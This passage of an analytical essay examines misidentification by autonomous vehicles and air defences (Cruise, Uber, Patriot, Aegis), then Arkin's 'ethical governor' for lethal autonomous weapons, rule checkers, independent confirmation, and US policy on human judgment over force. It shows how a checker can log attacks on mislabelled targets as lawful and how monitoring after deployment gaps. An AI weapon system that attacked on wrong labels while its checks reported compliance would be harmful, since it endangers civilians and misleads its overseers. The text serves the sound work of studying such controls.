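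Uber responded to the Tempe crash by adding a second person, but Cruise's car had nobody at the wheel. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona. According to a company interviewer's notes, one of them could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. A remote assistant could have done little anyway without realizing within a few seconds that the car had to stay where it was.

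California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. It found that the pull-over had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", and accused Cruise of not disclosing the pull-over at a meeting the day after the accident. The department said it learned of the dragging only from another agency. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, and a recall followed.

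Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators. Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. The firm attributed this to poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead.

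The firm's conclusion about intent deserves some caution. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators, and it could not determine which video the department had seen. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the firm's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. A permit system works only if the regulator finds out what happened, and in this case the regulator depended largely on the company for that information.

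### How often do such systems get it right?

A single new case would refute the claim that the remedies ended these errors, but a list of accidents can't show whether the errors have become rarer. Suppose air defences shoot down one friendly aircraft in a war with 10,000 friendly flights, and two in a later war with 100,000. Losses have doubled, but the loss rate per flight has fallen by four fifths.

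No published figure shows how many flights ships in the Red Sea identified correctly. Air Force Times reports that Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, and The War Zone quotes an officer as saying that over 30 US warships took part in the fighting. These figures suggest that crews made many correct decisions, but they are not enough to calculate an error rate.

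Cruise did publish a total, but it is of limited use. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the San Francisco accident was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. If such injuries occur at random, one in five million miles is consistent with a true average anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million (a 95 per cent interval). Even a precise average would not measure how reliably the software could tell a frontal collision from a side impact. Measuring that would require knowing how many collisions it had judged correctly.

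Errors that hurt nobody are also easy to miss. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American Reaper drone, but a technical malfunction kept its missiles from reaching the drone. The ship had made the same kind of mistake as the Gettysburg, but the malfunction prevented most of the consequences.

Official explanations also arrive late. The Navy took almost a year to publish its findings on the Gettysburg, and Iran took about 14 months to publish its final report on Flight 752. So any list of only officially explained cases will leave out most of the errors of the past year.

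## Can a machine that checks rules before acting avoid such errors?

Most remedies tried since 1988 changed how people train, what their screens show or how software labels objects. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, instead wanted armed robots to have a separate component that would check every proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast.

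### How the ethical governor works

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, described a prototype. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and works through these steps:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack. Its perception software supplies a class for the target, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a figure for how certain that class is.
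2. The governor turns this information, along with maps and mission data, into simple statements. Examples are "target is discriminated", meaning that the certainty is high enough, and "target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It retrieves the rules in force. The laws of war are in a long-term store, which nobody can change without special two-key permission, and the mission's rules of engagement are in a short-term one.
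4. It tests the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
5. If none applies, it looks for a rule that requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
6. It searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to bystanders and still destroy the target. If even the best choice does too much damage for the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.

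When the governor refuses an attack, it reports the rule that prevented the attack, and the robot continues its mission. The robot therefore holds fire by default, unlike Patriot's automatic mode, which fired unless somebody intervened.

Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

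Both simulations began with a correctly identified enemy. The researchers acknowledged "a major assumption" that a robot could identify targets accurately in battle and measure its own uncertainty. The weapons' effects were also hypothetical. The simulations therefore showed that the governor could apply its rules to a correct description, but not what happens when the description is wrong. Arkin had called his earlier design work "very preliminary" in a report that Schneier (2008) quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the governor.

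### What the guarantee depends on

Let *s* be the true situation, *e* the system's estimate of it, and *a* a proposed action. Write *L*(*s*, *a*) for "action *a* is lawful in situation *s*". A checker that works perfectly guarantees that the system carries out *a* only if

*L*(*e*, *a*) is true

The people who rely on the system want something else, that it carries out *a* only if

*L*(*s*, *a*) is true

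The two agree whenever the estimate is right about every fact the rules use. Suppose the system nevertheless does something unlawful. Then *L*(*s*, *a*) is false, but *L*(*e*, *a*) must have been true or the checker would have blocked the action. So the estimate was wrong about at least one of those facts. It follows that

probability of an unlawful action ≤ probability that the estimate is wrong about a fact the rules use

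Engineers can prove mathematically that the checker's code is correct, but the proof does nothing to reduce the right-hand side.

Suppose a weapon's sensors detect 1,000 protected objects, such as ambulances and buses, and its classifier labels 2 per cent of them as lawful targets. The checker correctly refuses to attack the other 980. If no other rule stops them, it approves attacks on the 20 mislabelled objects, because its rules permit attacks on lawful targets. Its log would record 20 lawful attacks and no violations. If the weapon also detects 50 real targets and recognises 90 per cent of them, it attacks 45 real targets and 20 protected objects, so 31 per cent of the objects it attacks are protected.

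The governor would have allowed the shot at the Tornado in the same way, because the computer had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. No law forbids shooting down a missile, the rules of self-defence called for it, and a missile has nobody on board to count as a bystander.

A rule checker is much more useful where the machine can reliably detect the facts its rules depend on. The operator who shot down Flight 752 in Tehran reportedly fired without the approval his procedures required. A launcher can check whether it has received an approval code far more easily than it can distinguish an airliner from a cruise missile. If the Iranian account is right, software that blocked launches without such a code would have saved the airliner, despite the wrong identification. The drawback is that a battery whose radio fails could not defend itself.

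The guarantee also holds when the estimate contains errors, as long as none of them makes a forbidden action look permitted. A weapon that mistakes a tank for an ambulance breaks no rule by holding fire, though it may fail to protect the people it was meant to defend.

### Can machines tell targets apart?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued in 2010 that machines cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. A sensor may detect a person, but whether that person is a lawful target often depends on what he is doing and why. The legal definition is of little help to programmers, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. On this view, the governor's rules would not prevent misidentification, because applying them depends on first identifying combatants, which no machine can do reliably. Human Rights Watch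 (2023) similarly considers human judgment essential for complying with the laws of war.

Arkin replied that people also find it hard to identify targets in battle, and that autonomous robots may eventually do it better. He argued that robots can only be compared fairly with what soldiers actually do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It may have better sensors, and fear or anger does not distort how it interprets their data. He also argued that a robot need not be prone to scenario fulfillment, which may have affected the Vincennes crew.

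People make such mistakes, but not everyone draws Arkin's conclusion from them. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, begins with his US Army Ranger platoon's long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 and argues for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons.

The Vincennes case is Arkin's best evidence. A program that took its data directly from the ship's main computer would not have received the false report of a descent or the false Mode II code. It is less clear whether the program would have held fire. If its programmers had encoded the standing order on tracks from Iran, it would still have treated the airliner as an assumed enemy that was approaching the ship and ignoring warnings.

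Arkin's point about self-preservation also applies less well to Aegis and Patriot than to a lone robot. A drone can hold fire even if it may be destroyed as a result, but Aegis and Patriot defend people, who could be killed if the system holds fire.

The other two cases support Sharkey. Patriot confused jets with missiles, even though their speeds usually differ greatly, and the difference between a civilian and a combatant is much harder to measure. Uber's software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, despite having more than five seconds and three kinds of sensor. Both failures show how far a classifier in use can fall short of what its builders assumed, though both systems are old and don't prove that later software must fail.

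Nobody has the figures to show whether software makes fewer of these errors than people. A fair test would give crews and software the same mix of tracks found in a real war and count the errors of both. The 2003 shootdowns do not provide this comparison because computers and crews both contributed to the errors.

Average error rates would not fully settle the question either, because a fault in software that an army installs everywhere can appear in every unit at once. The crews of the Vincennes and the Sides reached different conclusions from much the same data, but two copies of one program would have given the same answer.

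### Rules that depend less on the label

If the label is the part most likely to be wrong, designers can write rules that do not use it. A car might slow down for anything that could enter its lane before the car passes, whether the object is labeled a person, a bicycle or unknown.

The Tempe crash shows both the benefit and the drawback of such a rule. Uber's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 7.2 metres from the car's lane. At a normal walking pace of 1.3 metres per second, she could have reached the lane in that time. A rule that allowed for speeds of up to 2 metres per second would therefore have slowed the car at once. But something moving at that speed covers 11.2 metres in 5.6 seconds, so the car would also have slowed for every person on the pavement, parked bicycle and litter bin within that distance of its lane, making it almost impossible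 to drive through a town.

The rule becomes practical if it applies only to objects moving towards the lane. The software then has to keep each object's earlier positions when its label changes, which Uber's software did not do. But software that keeps them sometimes attaches one object's past to another. The reused track number on the Vincennes shows how two objects' records can be confused. A car would still slow needlessly for people who walk towards the road and stop at the kerb.

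Weapons can use similar rules. A rule could have barred Patriot from firing in self-defence at anything slower than, say, 1,200 feet per second, a limit between Postol's figures for the Tornado and for a HARM missile. Patriot would then not have fired at the Tornado, even without recognising it as a jet. But a slower enemy missile could then have destroyed the battery, so whoever sets such a limit has to know which missiles the enemy has.

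Rules about places do not depend on the target's label either. In Arkin's cemetery scenario, the map was enough to stop the attack, whoever the mourners were. A rule against firing at aircraft that climb steadily within a civil airway would have protected Flight 655. But an attacker could then pose as an airliner by flying the same way, and commanders in the Gulf had warned the Vincennes about that tactic.

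A rule that does not depend on how an object is classified can still fail if its other inputs are wrong. Cruise's collision software did not need to recognise the injured woman as a person, but it still got her position wrong.

### A second opinion

Another design requires a second, independent source to agree before the system acts. The table continues the example of the 1,000 protected objects and 50 real targets. Each classifier in it mislabels 2 per cent of protected objects and misses 10 per cent of real targets. These rates and the effect of the higher certainty threshold are invented.

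| Requirement for an attack | Protected objects attacked | Real targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 20 | 45 |
| One classifier with a higher certainty threshold | 5 | 30 |
| Two classifiers with independent errors | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| Two classifiers that share half of their errors | 10 | 42.5 |

Independent confirmation prevents far more mistaken attacks than the higher threshold does, and loses fewer real targets. But if the two classifiers share half of their errors, they cause 25 times as many mistaken attacks on protected objects as independent ones would (10 ÷ 0.4). A second Patriot battery, with the same kind of radar and software, was therefore a poor check on the first in Nathan White's case. A radar aircraft or an air traffic controller would have been better, since their equipment is unlikely to fail in the same way.

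Requiring confirmation before firing takes time and makes the weapon dependent on communications. The Gettysburg had a network for second opinions, but it worked only intermittently. If a weapon cannot fire without confirmation, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link.

### What to do when unsure

Every system does something when it cannot identify an object, even if its designers never chose what it should do. Uber's software treated an unknown object as stationary, so the car usually kept going. When an aircraft did not answer its IFF query, Patriot was more likely to classify it as a missile.

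Arkin and colleagues deliberately designed the governor not to permit an attack when certainty about the target is below a threshold, and they suggested that the robot could then manoeuvre to get a better look. Above the threshold, the governor does not take the remaining doubt into account. Its logic has only true and false statements, so targets identified with 90 per cent and 99.9 per cent certainty both become "discriminated".

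A checker could instead keep the classifier's probabilities and test the action against every label that is still plausible. Suppose a classifier gives a 90 per cent chance that a track is a missile, 8 per cent that it is a friendly jet and 2 per cent that it is an airliner. With a threshold of 85 per cent, the governor would label the track a missile and allow the launch. A checker that considers every label above 5 per cent would also test whether the launch is lawful if the track is a friendly jet, and would refuse it.

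That refusal would be a mistake nine times out of ten. By the threshold rule, firing at 90 per cent may well be the better choice when the track might instead be a jet with a crew of two. Refusing makes more sense as a temporary response while the crew checks the track's speed or calls another unit. If the missile is ten seconds away, there may not be time to do either.

The cutoff of 5 per cent was arbitrary. Engineers can choose one by testing the classifier on examples whose true labels they know, a method called conformal prediction. If they set the cutoff so that the list of plausible labels includes the right one for 98 per cent of protected test objects, it should also include the right one for about 98 per cent of new protected objects, as long as these resemble the test objects. Designers can then plan for an error rate of about 2 per cent, but some 20 of every 1,000 new protected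 objects would still have a list without the right label.

The requirement that new objects resemble the test objects is hard to meet in war. Patriot crews in Kuwait saw false missile tracks that the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce, so engineers who had used that trainer to set their cutoff would have learned nothing about those tracks.

### US policy on human judgment

The United States has no general ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires verification of hardware and software, and realistic testing. Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, said it "does not prohibit the development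 of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but the directive gives no standard for determining whether they exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could mean a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people could not even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

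The memorandum, which does not use the phrase "human judgment", requires AI systems to be reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", while robustness includes performing outside the intended conditions. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles could have passed a reliability test, but they were not robust when many friendly jets were in the air.

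NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous ones. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine describes a possible future. Still, such systems would move people from starting actions to monitoring them, a change that Hawley found people handle badly.

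Congress may define human judgment more precisely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, fail-safes for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but does not describe what that judgment would involve. The full Senate had not yet taken up the bill.

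Some of these requirements address faults in the earlier cases. None of the data recorders worked when Patriot shot down Nathan White, so required records might have shown where the false track came from. Adequate monitoring data could have shown the crew the Tornado's speed. Requiring a way to intervene would have added little, because the Patriot crews already had one but lacked a reason to use it.

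Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed that people must take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Sky News Arabia noted that Bessent did not mention a written text, a definition of the decisions covered or any means of verification.

The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their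 systems after deployment. Without such monitoring, a classifier's error rate could rise in the field while the rule checker still classed every attack as lawful.
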